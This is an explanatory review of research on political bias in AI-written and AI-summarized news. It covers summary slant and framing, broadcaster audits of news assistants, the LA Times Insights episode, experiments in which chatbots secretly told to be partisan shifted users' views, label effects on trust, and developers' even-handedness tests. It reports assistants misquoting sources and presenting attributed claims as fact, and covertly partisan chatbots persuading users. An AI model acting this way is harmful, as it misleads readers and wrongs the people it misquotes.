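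A summary's slant may depend on the article's outlet as well as its text. The browsers softened 62% of right-leaning articles from left-leaning outlets, compared with 42% of those from centrist outlets. When neutral articles gained a slant, it was usually the outlet's own. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% received right-leaning summaries and 1% received left-leaning ones. This would fit the effect of outlet names that Park and Kim measured, but neutral articles from different outlets could also differ in ways that the ratings missed.

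Averages also hide differences between subjects. On immigration, the browsers softened 36% of right-leaning articles and 16% of left-leaning ones. On the Middle East, they softened 45% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones.

### How much of the softening is real

Some of the measured reduction could arise because GPT-5.2 was instructed to ignore views that a writer merely quotes or describes. "This tax is theft" counts as slant in a column because it is the writer's own view, but "the author argues that this tax is theft" may not count in a summary because it describes somebody else's. A summary could therefore report a column's argument at full strength and still score as neutral. Attributing the view to its author is a real improvement, but it does not make the argument milder.

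Length could have a similar effect. A summary has fewer clues to slant than its article, so a judge that defaults to center may label it neutral for lack of evidence. The researchers compared GPT-5.2's ratings with a person's on 25 articles and their 75 summaries. The two agreed on 80% of ideology ratings and 82% of ratings of stance toward Republicans. That agreement is respectable, but the sample is too small to show whether the errors differed between articles and summaries.

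The first problem affects the results for emotion less because they don't depend on whose opinion a sentence expresses. The browsers' summaries reduced anger for 56.1% of the articles that expressed it and added anger for only 2.3% of the others. They reduced fear for 21.2% of the fearful articles but added it for 11.7% of the others.

Condensing an article can soften it, but it was also the usual cause when summaries conveyed more fear than the original. Summaries turned a long, hedged discussion into a blunt claim, and a detailed account of a contested primary election into a "flashpoint". In one case, only the order changed. The article began with firefighters bringing a fire under control and then explained how it started, while the summaries began with the fire breaking out.

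### Studies that found tilts and new framing

Three other studies seem to contradict the finding that summaries reduce bias, but each used a different baseline.

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, collected 20,344 articles on abortion, gun control, health care, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models (LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and Google's PaLM 2) wrote three summaries of each article: one with no political instruction, one favoring Democrats and one favoring Republicans. The researchers then trained programs to tell the neutral summaries from each partisan set. If two sets are hard to tell apart, they are similar, so the tilt of the neutral summaries is:

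> tilt = accuracy in telling neutral from pro-Democratic − accuracy in telling neutral from pro-Republican

For example, if a program can tell neutral summaries from pro-Democratic ones 55% of the time and from pro-Republican ones 58% of the time, the tilt is −3 points. A negative tilt means that the neutral summaries are more like the pro-Democratic ones. The average tilt was −2.83, and the largest was PaLM 2's on gun control (−9.49). Vicuna's average was −0.04.

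This is weak evidence of bias in the summaries because the formula leaves out the source articles. If the articles were closer to the Democratic versions, a faithful summary would be too. A model might also write pro-Republican summaries in a more exaggerated style, which would place them further from the neutral summaries even if the neutral ones favored neither party. The models are also old and mostly small. Still, the direction of the result matches the browsers' tendency to preserve criticism of Republicans better than praise, and a summary can be milder than its article and still slightly closer to one party's language.

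In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four models summarize 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini labeled each interview and summary positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the interview's in 21.9% to 26.2% of cases, depending on the model that wrote the summary. The researchers call this a change of framing, although the labels measure tone, not which aspects of an event the summary stresses.

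| Model | Negative to neutral | Neutral to negative | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 8.6% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 8.9% | 8.0% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 9.9% | 7.7% | 22.1% |
| Phi-3 mini | 13.1% | 7.3% | 26.2% |

The changes went in both directions and partly canceled out. Some could be errors by GPT-4o-mini, since random labeling mistakes also produce changes in both directions. About one summary in 20 was noticeably closer to the beginning of the interview than to the middle, similar to the effect of source order in summaries of several articles. If an interview opens with an accusation and the reply comes later, such a summary would favor the accuser.

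*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) is the strongest challenge to the idea that models tone news down. It compares one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems with the BBC's own one-sentence versions. In the paper's example, the BBC's version reports that, according to a study, shops in South Africa sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. The machine's version opens with a country "hit by a growing scandal", which adds a judgment about the event. It leaves out the study, and also the types of meat, which would let readers judge for themselves.

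Three GPT models voted on whether each of 15,499 summaries was framed, meaning that it promoted a particular interpretation. Experts who checked 320 of the summaries agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" labels and found framing in 16.3% of the summaries labeled "not framed". Pastorino and Moosavi used these rates to correct the counts. If the models labeled 60 of 100 summaries as framed, the corrected rate would be 0.60 × 77.8% + 0.40 × 16.3%, or about 53%.

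Nearly all the larger models framed political news more often than human summaries did, and many of them also exceeded the human rate of 31% for health and science. Length could explain part of the gap, because framed texts tended to be longer. Further training on the BBC's summaries was associated with less framing, so framing isn't an unavoidable result of writing short summaries.

These results are compatible with those from the browsers. A single sentence has to take one angle, while a browser's summary has room for several points. One study also compares summaries with full articles and the other with a professional's summary, so a machine summary can be less partisan than its source article and still more dramatic than an editor's summary.

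### Assistants that search before they summarize

Results are worse when an assistant has to find its sources as well as summarize them. The BBC tested this in a study published in February 2025, then repeated the study with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports figures from the latest round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited those figures in July 2026, in coverage of a United Nations event.

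Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and "editorialization", which means adding words that imply a judgment absent from the cited source.

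They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three each had them in fewer than 25%. For the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second.

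One answer from Gemini to a question from Radio France, "Did Elon Musk do a Nazi salute?", combined several of these faults:

- It relied on a satirical radio segment as if it were a news report, and changed the wording of a quotation from it.
- The link for the segment led to a video from a British newspaper, *The Telegraph*, which contained none of the information.
- It said that the gesture was part of Musk's appeals to white supremacists and other extremists. Gemini had found this on Wikipedia, which attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited an article in *Le Monde*. In Gemini's answer, the media outlets had disappeared and the claim read as established fact.

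The third fault shows how attribution can disappear in stages. Each step from newspaper to encyclopedia to chatbot shortens the text a little, and the chatbot's reader cannot tell whose opinion they are reading.

Answers to questions that call for judgment had significant problems more often than answers to factual questions. Excluding sourcing problems, the rate was 40% for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

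The EBU's 45% is a share of whole answers, while the browsers' 82.8% accuracy is a share of sentences. Only 26.5% of the browsers' summaries had every sentence supported, so about three in four contained at least one flaw. The journalists found a problem of any size in 81% of the assistants' answers. The results therefore differ more in how serious the flaws were than in how common they were, and the assistants had the harder task. The journalists may also have been stricter because they were judging how rival products used their own employers' work. The assistants they tested date from mid-2025, so the exact rates are out of date.

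### When a milder summary misleads

On March 3, 2025, the *Los Angeles Times* introduced Insights, an AI tool for its opinion pieces. UTS (2025), an Australian university, says it adds an annotated summary with "different views on the topic from a variety of sources". The tool annotated a column by Gustavo Arellano marking 100 years since four council members with ties to the Ku Klux Klan were removed in Anaheim, California. The Decoder's *LA Times AI tool lasts just one day* reports that Arellano had called the Klan's presence a "stain" on the city's history.

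Under the heading "Different Views on the Topic", the tool generated a note that local histories occasionally present the 1920s Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" responding to social change, "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". The newspaper removed the note from the column a day after the launch.

The sentence treats the Klan too mildly but does not quite defend it. Its last four words can be read as criticizing those histories for playing down the danger. TheWrap's *The LA Times Has 'Moved On' From AI-Driven Bias Meter* quotes managing editor Hector Becerra as saying that the note "did not defend the KKK" but was worded so passively that some people found it too soft. Arellano pointed out that news reports had left out the last four words. Human journalists had changed the text's meaning by shortening it, as models do. The Daily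 Beast's headline, *MAGA Newspaper Owner's AI Bot Defends KKK*, went further than the note.

The tool's design made false balance likely, because a section that always offers "different views" needs an opposing view even for a column that condemns the Klan. The wording made the problem worse. "Some local histories have played down the Klan's racism" would have conveyed the same information and left no doubt about who was at fault. The newspaper was still using Insights on other opinion pieces in April 2025.

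There are good reasons to tone news down, since partisan coverage increases hostility between supporters of different parties and constant negativity puts some people off the news altogether. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* also gives the main argument against doing so, which is that readers use emphasis and emotion to judge how important or urgent an event is, and can learn from openly judgmental language where the journalist stands. The browsers' developers also don't ask readers whether they want a milder version, whereas people choose some other tools because those tools neutralize several outlets' reports.

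The argument is easier to settle for particular words than for tone in general. These invented changes would all make a text sound calmer:

| Article | Summary | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| The council "rammed through" the extension | The council approved the extension | The reporter's opinion of the council |
| The organizer "falsely claimed" that thefts had risen | The organizer raised concerns about thefts | The finding that the claim was wrong |
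| Police shot and killed a man | A man died after an encounter with police | Who killed him, and how |

The first change is an improvement, but the other two introduce informational bias because they remove facts that are uncomfortable for someone. Current tests would have trouble distinguishing the improvement from the bias. A classifier might rate all three summaries as more neutral than the article, and a sentence-by-sentence accuracy check would accept them because each statement is true.

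A more useful test would start with articles in which the reporter established that a claim was false or that a particular person was responsible. Researchers could then count how many summaries include that finding, and compare the rates for findings that embarrass the left and those that embarrass the right.

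## What biased generated news does to readers' opinions and trust

Readers of slanted news may notice the slant, change their minds about the issue, or lose trust in the publisher, and any of these can happen without the others. In one experiment, partisan chatbots changed people's opinions even though almost half of those people did not recognize the bias. In another, labeling headlines as AI-written made readers doubt them even when they were true. Few experiments have used full news articles with the mild slant that models produce by default, so some of the conclusions below are inferences.

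### Whether readers notice

Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025), in *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, asked six people to rate articles without telling them which ones a model had edited or written. They started with 11 human-written articles from 2023 and 2024 that covered a range of political, racial and gender bias. GPT-4o edited each article, then wrote its own on the same topic. The researchers removed stray asterisks and other signs of a model's work, and presented the texts in random order.

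The ratings ran from −3 to +3. For race and gender, a negative score meant hostility toward a group and a positive one meant support, for instance by quoting the people affected. An article on immigration that never mentioned the minorities involved scored zero. These are the average changes from the original articles:

| Rating | Edited by GPT-4o | Written by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Race | +0.31 | +0.23 |
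| Gender | +0.17 | −0.02 |
| Politics (negative is left) | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| Tone (negative is hostile) | +0.05 | +0.49 |
| Seems factual | +0.30 | −0.41 |

Kaeberlein and Alikhani conclude that GPT-4o pulls articles toward neutral. Hostile articles became milder, but supportive ones also tended to lose some of their support, which could mean that GPT-4o had removed the voices of the people affected. The data are too weak to establish a pull toward neutral, because only two of the 20 shifts tested were statistically significant, and one would be expected by chance. Articles with extreme ratings also tend to get milder ones when they are rated again, even if the text is unchanged, because extreme ratings are partly due to chance.

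Readers found politely worded articles more truthful, whether a person had written them alone or GPT-4o had edited them. This is a correlation, and careful reporters may simply be more polite. But if polite wording itself makes articles more believable, a model that makes a false or one-sided article more polite also makes its bias harder to notice.

Kaeberlein and Alikhani then had an automatic scorer built on a language model rate the same texts on the same scale. It matched the human ratings for 39% of the texts on race, 30% on gender, 21% on politics and 18% on tone. Random guessing on a seven-point scale would match about 14%. This test is strict because it counts a miss by one point the same as a miss by five, but the scorer also made systematic mistakes. It rated almost every neutral article as left-leaning. It also gave the same score to an article that dismissed sexism and racism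 as fictional and one that explained why they are wrong, apparently because both used the same words. Such scores are a poor substitute for readers' ratings, although the six mostly American volunteers who rated the texts can't represent readers in general either.

A larger experiment suggests that many people miss even strong bias. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to be partisan with some of them. Only 54% of those who used a partisan version later said it was probably or definitely biased. The milder slant of ordinary generated news is presumably harder to recognize.

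Explanations can help readers notice bias, but they can also make readers see bias that isn't there. *Plausibility Machines* compared how people rated an article's bias before and after reading an explanation by an expert or by a language model. The models' explanations changed the ratings more than the experts' did. Ratings generally became more accurate, but a model asked to find bias will usually find some, and people who read a model's explanation of an article with little or no bias overestimated its bias.

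### The belief that machines are neutral

One possible reason people miss the bias is that they don't expect any from a machine. Psychologists call this the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut that associates technology with neutrality. In *Exploring the News Judgment of Large Language Models*, Long, McCray and colleagues (2025) review research suggesting that people may consider AI more objective than human writers, and warn that this could increase the harm from biased text. For example, in a workshop that Ku, Zhang and colleagues (2024) held for *GenPod*, a study of generated news podcasts, one of the eight participants said that "AI has no personal bias" and so would not favor certain viewpoints.

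Most people do not seem to believe that machines are neutral. If they did, telling them that AI wrote a story should make them trust it more, but in the label experiments described below, it made them trust it less. Users in the Stanford study also overwhelmingly saw popular models as left-leaning. The 46% of Fisher and colleagues' participants who missed the bias may have believed that machines are neutral, or they may have known too little about the topics to notice it.

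Whether readers think AI is neutral probably depends on the situation. A person asked about AI and politics may be suspicious of both, yet accept a chatbot's account of a new housing law without wondering whether it has a political slant. In the survey Simon describes, 75% of people who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers, but people can trust a source without thinking it neutral.

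### What partisan chatbots did to opinions

Fisher and colleagues recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Hidden instructions made the chatbot, GPT-3.5, liberal for some participants and conservative for others, while a third group used a neutral version. Participants had to send at least three messages in each of two tasks and sent about five on average.

In the first task, they learned about two obscure topics and rated their opinions on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation. Conservatives usually support one of the topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve, and liberals usually support the other, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife protection law. The researchers reported the results as regression coefficients. A coefficient of 0.98, for example, means that the odds of a larger shift were e^0.98, or about 2.7, times as high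 as with the neutral chatbot.

| Participants | Chatbot | Topic conservatives support | Topic liberals support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Liberal | 2.3 times, to the left | No clear effect |
| Democrats | Conservative | 2.7 times, to the right | 4.2 times, to the right |
| Republicans | Liberal | 2.2 times, to the left | No clear effect |
| Republicans | Conservative | No clear effect | 4.1 times, to the right |

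People moved toward the chatbot's position even when it opposed their own party's. The effect was unclear only in cases where the chatbot took the side usually associated with the topic. Republicans probably already agreed with the conservative chatbot about covenant marriage and similar proposals. On the liberal topics, the neutral chatbot also moved both parties to the left, so the liberal version had little additional effect. The experiment can't show whether the neutral chatbot was slanted or whether people liked these policies more once they understood them.

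In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing a city's remaining funds among four departments. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then submitted a final version. These are the average changes, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose chatbot took the other party's side:

| Department | Democrats with conservative chatbot | Republicans with liberal chatbot |
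|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Both groups moved about 8.4% of the money to the other side's usual priorities, though some of this might have happened after any conversation. Two of the four changes in each column were statistically significant when compared with those made by people who used the neutral chatbot: education and veterans for Democrats, and education and public safety for Republicans.

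### Whether awareness protects people

Participants who recognized the bias shifted their opinions about as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI than average seemed slightly less affected. Fisher and colleagues suggest that education about AI could be a more robust defense than changing the models alone.

The evidence that knowing about AI protects people from a chatbot's bias is weak. In the opinion task, AI knowledge made a significant difference only for Democrats on the conservative topics. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and people who claim to know more may differ in other ways. Fisher and colleagues describe adding AI knowledge to their equation as a control variable, which shows only whether knowledgeable people shifted differently overall. To show that the chatbot's bias affected them less, the equation would also need a term that combines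 knowledge with the type of chatbot. The same applies to the result on noticing the bias, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect a protective effect.

The Reuters Institute's survey, *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, tested people's knowledge of AI with true-or-false questions instead of asking them to rate themselves. According to fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a researcher's published notes on the survey, people who knew more used and trusted AI slightly less, once the analysis controlled for their greater awareness of the tools. Knowledge of AI's limitations accounted for the difference. Lower trust may make readers more careful, but the survey did not test whether it protects their opinions.

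### From conversation to reading

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer objections and adapt to the person. This probably matters most for the budget task, in which 48% of participants asked the chatbot for its opinion. The first task was closer to reading an article. About 81% of participants began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% sought the chatbot's opinion. They mostly used it to look up information, so the results should apply fairly well to AI answers about unfamiliar news.

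The partisan and neutral chatbots differed in framing, but not significantly in persuasion techniques such as repetition or appeals to authority. The conservative version stressed security and safety more than the neutral one did, while the liberal version put more emphasis on fairness and the economy. A news article about a city budget can frame its subject in the same ways without any conversation.

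Direct evidence shows that generated text can persuade people who only read it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a generated message arguing for or against a public policy. The messages shifted readers' views by almost 10 percentage points on average. A news report with a slight slant would probably have a smaller effect than these arguments.

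In *GenPod*, Ku and colleagues had language models turn actual news articles about food delivery workers and about disputes among sports fans during the Olympics into two podcasts. One stressed solutions, and the other stressed problems and conflict. Both used the same articles, voices and music, and each ran just under four minutes. The analysis covered 65 listeners, who each heard one version and rated their emotions before and after. The solution-focused version reduced negative emotions significantly more than the other. In some cases it may also have made listeners more confident that they could do something about the problem.

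This is good evidence that a model's framing can affect an audience even when the source articles are the same. But the listeners were young (23 on average), and the researchers deliberately made the two versions very different. They also measured feelings, which do not always change opinions about policy.

Research on human journalism suggests that slanted news can influence votes outside the laboratory. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 led 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. Those viewers could watch the channel every day, whereas Fisher and colleagues measured opinions right after a single session. One mildly slanted article probably changes few minds, but reading many that lean the same way could have a larger effect. The experiments on generated text described here did not follow people long enough to measure it.

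### Comfort with AI-made news

Most people say they don't want AI to make their news. The Reuters Institute surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine countries from August 14 to September 28, 2026. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI and 19% with AI-made news with some human oversight. Notes by fg-zettelkasten put the figure for news made by people at 67%.

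These attitudes have hardly changed. NewscastStudio's *Public use of generative AI grows* (2025) reported 12% for fully generated news in the previous year's survey and 62% for human-made news. It also reported 43% for news made mainly by a person with AI's help. The difference between 43% and 19% suggests that people care about who is in charge and that a brief human check of a generated article does little to reassure them, though the comparison is approximate because the two figures come from different years.

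Bias is only one possible reason for the discomfort. Respondents expected AI to make news cheaper to produce but less transparent and less trustworthy. They were especially uncomfortable with its use in commentary and opinion, where readers may want to know that a person holds the view they are reading.

Yet Simon reports that 72% of people who get news from AI trusted its answers. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts the figure at 44% of active users, citing the institute's other large survey, the *Digital News Report 2026*. Differences in the questions or in the countries surveyed may explain the gap. Even the higher figure is compatible with widespread discomfort, because the few people who use AI for news have chosen to do so. Simon also reports that 64% said they used AI because it was faster or easier, while 21% considered it more reliable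 than other sources, so many people rely on AI answers without having decided that those answers are better.

### What a label does to trust

Surveys measure people's views of AI-made news in general, while experiments with labels test how people respond to a particular text when they learn that AI was involved.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made, because they assume full AI automation*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) had 4,976 people in the United States and Britain judge true and false news headlines, some written by people and some by AI. Labeling a headline "AI-generated" made it seem less accurate and made people less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and even when a person had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of labeling a headline "false".

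Participants assumed that "AI-generated" meant nobody had supervised the work. A newspaper that uses a model to shorten a reporter's story could therefore lose credibility even if its staff supervised the work.

Toff and Simon (2023) found a similar penalty for full articles in *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, an experiment with American readers and real AI-generated news. Readers trusted an article less when it carried an AI label, although they didn't rate it as less accurate or less fair. The drop was mostly among people who already trusted the news more and knew more about how journalists work. A newspaper that labels its articles therefore risks losing the trust of its most loyal readers. Listing the sources behind an article removed most of the penalty, perhaps because readers could judge the evidence themselves.

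Gallegos and colleagues told some participants that an AI expert had written a policy message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the message shifted opinions by about the same amount under either label. Participants also found it about equally accurate under either label, unlike those in Altay and Gilardi's experiment. The results may differ because Altay and Gilardi tested headlines, which give readers little to judge except the label, while a full argument gives them reasons.

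### Distrust of the label or of the text

A label tells readers how a publisher made an article, not whether the article is slanted. Readers who distrust every labeled article will therefore reject balanced ones along with biased ones. To separate the two kinds of distrust, researchers need to vary the label and the slant independently. These invented trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show the design:

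| | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced article | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Slanted article | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Here the label lowers the score by 0.4 points and the slant lowers it by 0.8. If researchers compared only an unlabeled balanced article with a labeled slanted one, they would find a drop of 1.2 points but could not tell how much of it came from the slant. The full design could also show whether readers judge a slant more harshly when they think a machine is responsible. If they do, the labeled slanted article might score 3.0 instead of 3.8.

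Each of the experiments above covers only part of this table. Altay and Gilardi varied the label separately from the author and from whether the headline was true, so they can attribute the penalty to the label, but they did not vary political slant. Kaeberlein and Alikhani used no labels, so any change in their ratings came from the text. Their readers found the articles that GPT-4o wrote from a topic alone less factual than the originals, but this doesn't show that bias was the cause. The rating also depended on whether an article cited sources, and GPT-4o may have cited fewer.

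There is therefore good evidence that a label can lower trust, but little evidence that readers lose trust because generated text is biased. To lose trust for that reason, they must notice the bias and know or guess that a language model generated the text. Simon reports that 24% of people had seen an AI label in the past week, but the American newspapers whose articles Russell and colleagues checked rarely disclosed their use of AI. If labels lower trust in a newspaper and undisclosed use does not, newspapers have a reason not to disclose their use of AI unless the law requires it.

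### Harm to the people in the story

A biased article can hurt the people it describes even if it changes no reader's politics. Suppose a generated report on the Eastmere vote falsely quotes the petition's organizer as praising the shelter. The 900 people who signed might think she had betrayed them, and she would have to persuade each of them that the quotation was wrong. Even if Yoo and Shin overestimated the rate of reversed quotations, a single one would be enough to cause this harm.

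Other outlets may also repeat the quotation, and a chatbot that retrieves the article may present it as the organizer's opinion long after the newspaper has corrected it. This is an inference from how retrieval works. None of the experiments above measured what happened to people misquoted by a model.

Researchers have studied the effects of stereotyped coverage more closely in human journalism. Long and colleagues cite an analysis of American television news by Dixon and Linz (2000), which found that Black people appeared disproportionately as lawbreakers and White people as victims, while Latinos were often absent. Such coverage can reinforce stereotypes and distort the audience's idea of who is in danger. Generated articles with the same pattern would probably have the same effect, since readers see the portrayal and not how it was produced. It is unclear how often current models produce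 this pattern in news, and the evidence from older models is mixed.

Missing voices are harder to notice than insults. If a model edits a story about the shelter and removes the only interview with a resident, the story may look more neutral. Readers then learn about the residents only from the mayor, the hospital manager and the petition's organizer. The residents lose their chance to answer the claim about thefts, and they can't ask for a correction because nothing in the article is false.

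### When many outlets use the same few models

Human reporters and editors have different habits, so some of their biases cancel out across newspapers, but newspapers that use the same model may share its biases. An experiment by Long and colleagues shows that even models from different companies can share a bias. The researchers asked eight models from six companies, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, to act as assignment editors at newspapers in Charlotte, Minneapolis and Phoenix. Each time, a model received 20 invented missing-person cases, with race and gender assigned at random, and chose a few for in-depth coverage.

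Seven of the eight models chose people described as Black more often than people described as white. GPT-4o chose them about twice as often. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking chose the two groups about equally often. When the cases gave names typical of each group instead of stating race, most of the difference disappeared.

The human press has done the opposite, favoring missing white women. The models' preference might correct that imbalance at a single newspaper, but if nearly every newspaper relied on such models, it would create a new one, with the same cases neglected everywhere.

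When newspapers choose the same stories, they cover fewer cases between them. Suppose ten newspapers each publish one story on each of four cases, chosen from the same 20. If they choose independently and at random, the chance that all ten ignore a particular case is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so around 18 of the cases get at least one story. If all ten follow a model that always picks the same four, the other 16 get none, although the newspapers still publish 40 stories in total. The real difference would be smaller, because human editors already copy one another and use the same news agencies, and models do not always make the same selection every time.

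The same reasoning applies to political slant. Most of the models in Bruinsma and colleagues' Swedish test took similar positions, so switching between them might make little difference. Grok was an exception, so the outcome depends partly on which models newsrooms choose. These results come from testing models, so it is still an inference that newspapers sharing a model become more alike. Editors choose the subjects, supply the material and can change the draft.

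Shared bias would also be harder for readers to detect. A reader who doubts a story can check a second newspaper, as Fan and colleagues' annotators did. If the same model has omitted the residents' side from both newspapers, the second story will seem to confirm the first.

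## Ways to reduce the bias and what each costs

Developers and publishers can reduce bias by changing a model's training, the material it writes from, the finished text, or the rules for publishing it. The easiest remedies mostly fix wording. Finding missing facts and voices is harder and usually takes several sources and a person to read them.

### Balancing the training text

A developer could start by balancing the political text in a model's training data. Ceron and colleagues calculate that balancing OLMo 3's main pretraining collection would mean deleting about 43% of the left-leaning documents or repeating many of the right-leaning ones.

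Deleting articles to balance the training text would also remove information, for instance about renewable energy and affordable housing. The result might still be unbalanced, because the researchers' classifier missed left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones. At its error rates, a collection with equal numbers of articles labeled left and right could contain about 27% more left-leaning text than right-leaning text. On a question such as whether vaccines work, equal amounts of text from both sides would teach the model false balance. The benefit is uncertain because none of the studies described above trained a model on balanced text and then had it write news.

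Post-training data is easier to balance because there is much less of it. In *PoliTune*, Agiza and colleagues gave models a slant by adjusting a small share of their parameters. This takes little computing power, and a developer could try the same technique to remove a slant. The data still needs cleaning, however. Agiza and colleagues found raw social media posts too disorganized to train on reliably, so they had a larger model write cleaner versions. A developer who did the same might pass the larger model's slant on to the new one.

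### Training for even-handedness

Developers have said more about a different approach, which is to reward a model for treating both sides alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company writes down traits it wants its Claude models to have, such as answering so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". The company then uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make answers with those traits more likely. Anthropic also puts similar guidance in the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives before each conversation in the company's own app.

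The company measures the result with paired prompts, two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one request is to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, strengthens health care, and the other is to argue the opposite. A model judge then compares the two answers. If one is three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points, the pair gets a low score for even-handedness, even if everything in both answers is true.

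In November 2025 Anthropic published results for 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own.

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt used in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic was testing its own product by its own definition of fairness. It acknowledges that a system prompt can appreciably change a model's score, so GPT-5 might have done better with one. The company did publish the prompts and grading instructions, so others can repeat the test. It also tried other graders, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the pairs it graded, while people in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. The models were consistent, but they could be making the same mistakes.

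According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, when GPT-5 and Claude graded pairs of answers, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it. Claude failed such pairs. Claude's standard is better for news, because answering one side's question vaguely does not treat the two sides equally.

A model could get a perfect score and still write one-sided articles, because two equally one-sided essays pass the test. The tasks that Anthropic lists include persuasive essays, stories and jokes but not news reports. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged an opposing view in 46% of its answers, more often than any other model tested. Anthropic gives no score for a version of Claude without the trait training, so these results don't show how much the training helped.

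### OpenAI's test and newer scores

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) had presented a test with about 500 questions. They cover 100 topics, each with five wordings that run from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (unbiased) to 1, looking for five faults:

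- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying it
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side of a question that has several
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The two GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. OpenAI developed the grading rules using reference answers it wrote itself, so the test measures how closely the models match the company's own idea of objectivity. The test did not cover web search, which ChatGPT can use for breaking news.

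OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. In Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the share for ChatGPT were similar, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones. That is still very low and hard to reconcile with what outsiders have found.

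Newer scores come mostly from Anthropic. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026. By October, Anthropic was reporting 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) from The Stochastic Parrot, an AI-run site. The site could not find how many prompt pairs or which grader Anthropic had used. It ran 36 pairs of its own on Haiku and Sonnet, and a judge from another company found the answers even-handed in 34 to 36 of them. Even 36 out of 36 would be compatible with a true rate of about 90%, so the test is too small to confirm the 99%. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reports that the company still uses its own test but gives no new scores.

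### Why outside tests look worse

In *The Washington Post*'s test of June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%, The Decoder reports. Anthropic's models of that spring had scored about 95% on the company's own test, which measures whether Claude helps liberals and conservatives equally well. Both results can be right, because the *Post* tested which arguments a model offers when the question takes no side. Newsroom requests are usually closer to the *Post*'s questions.

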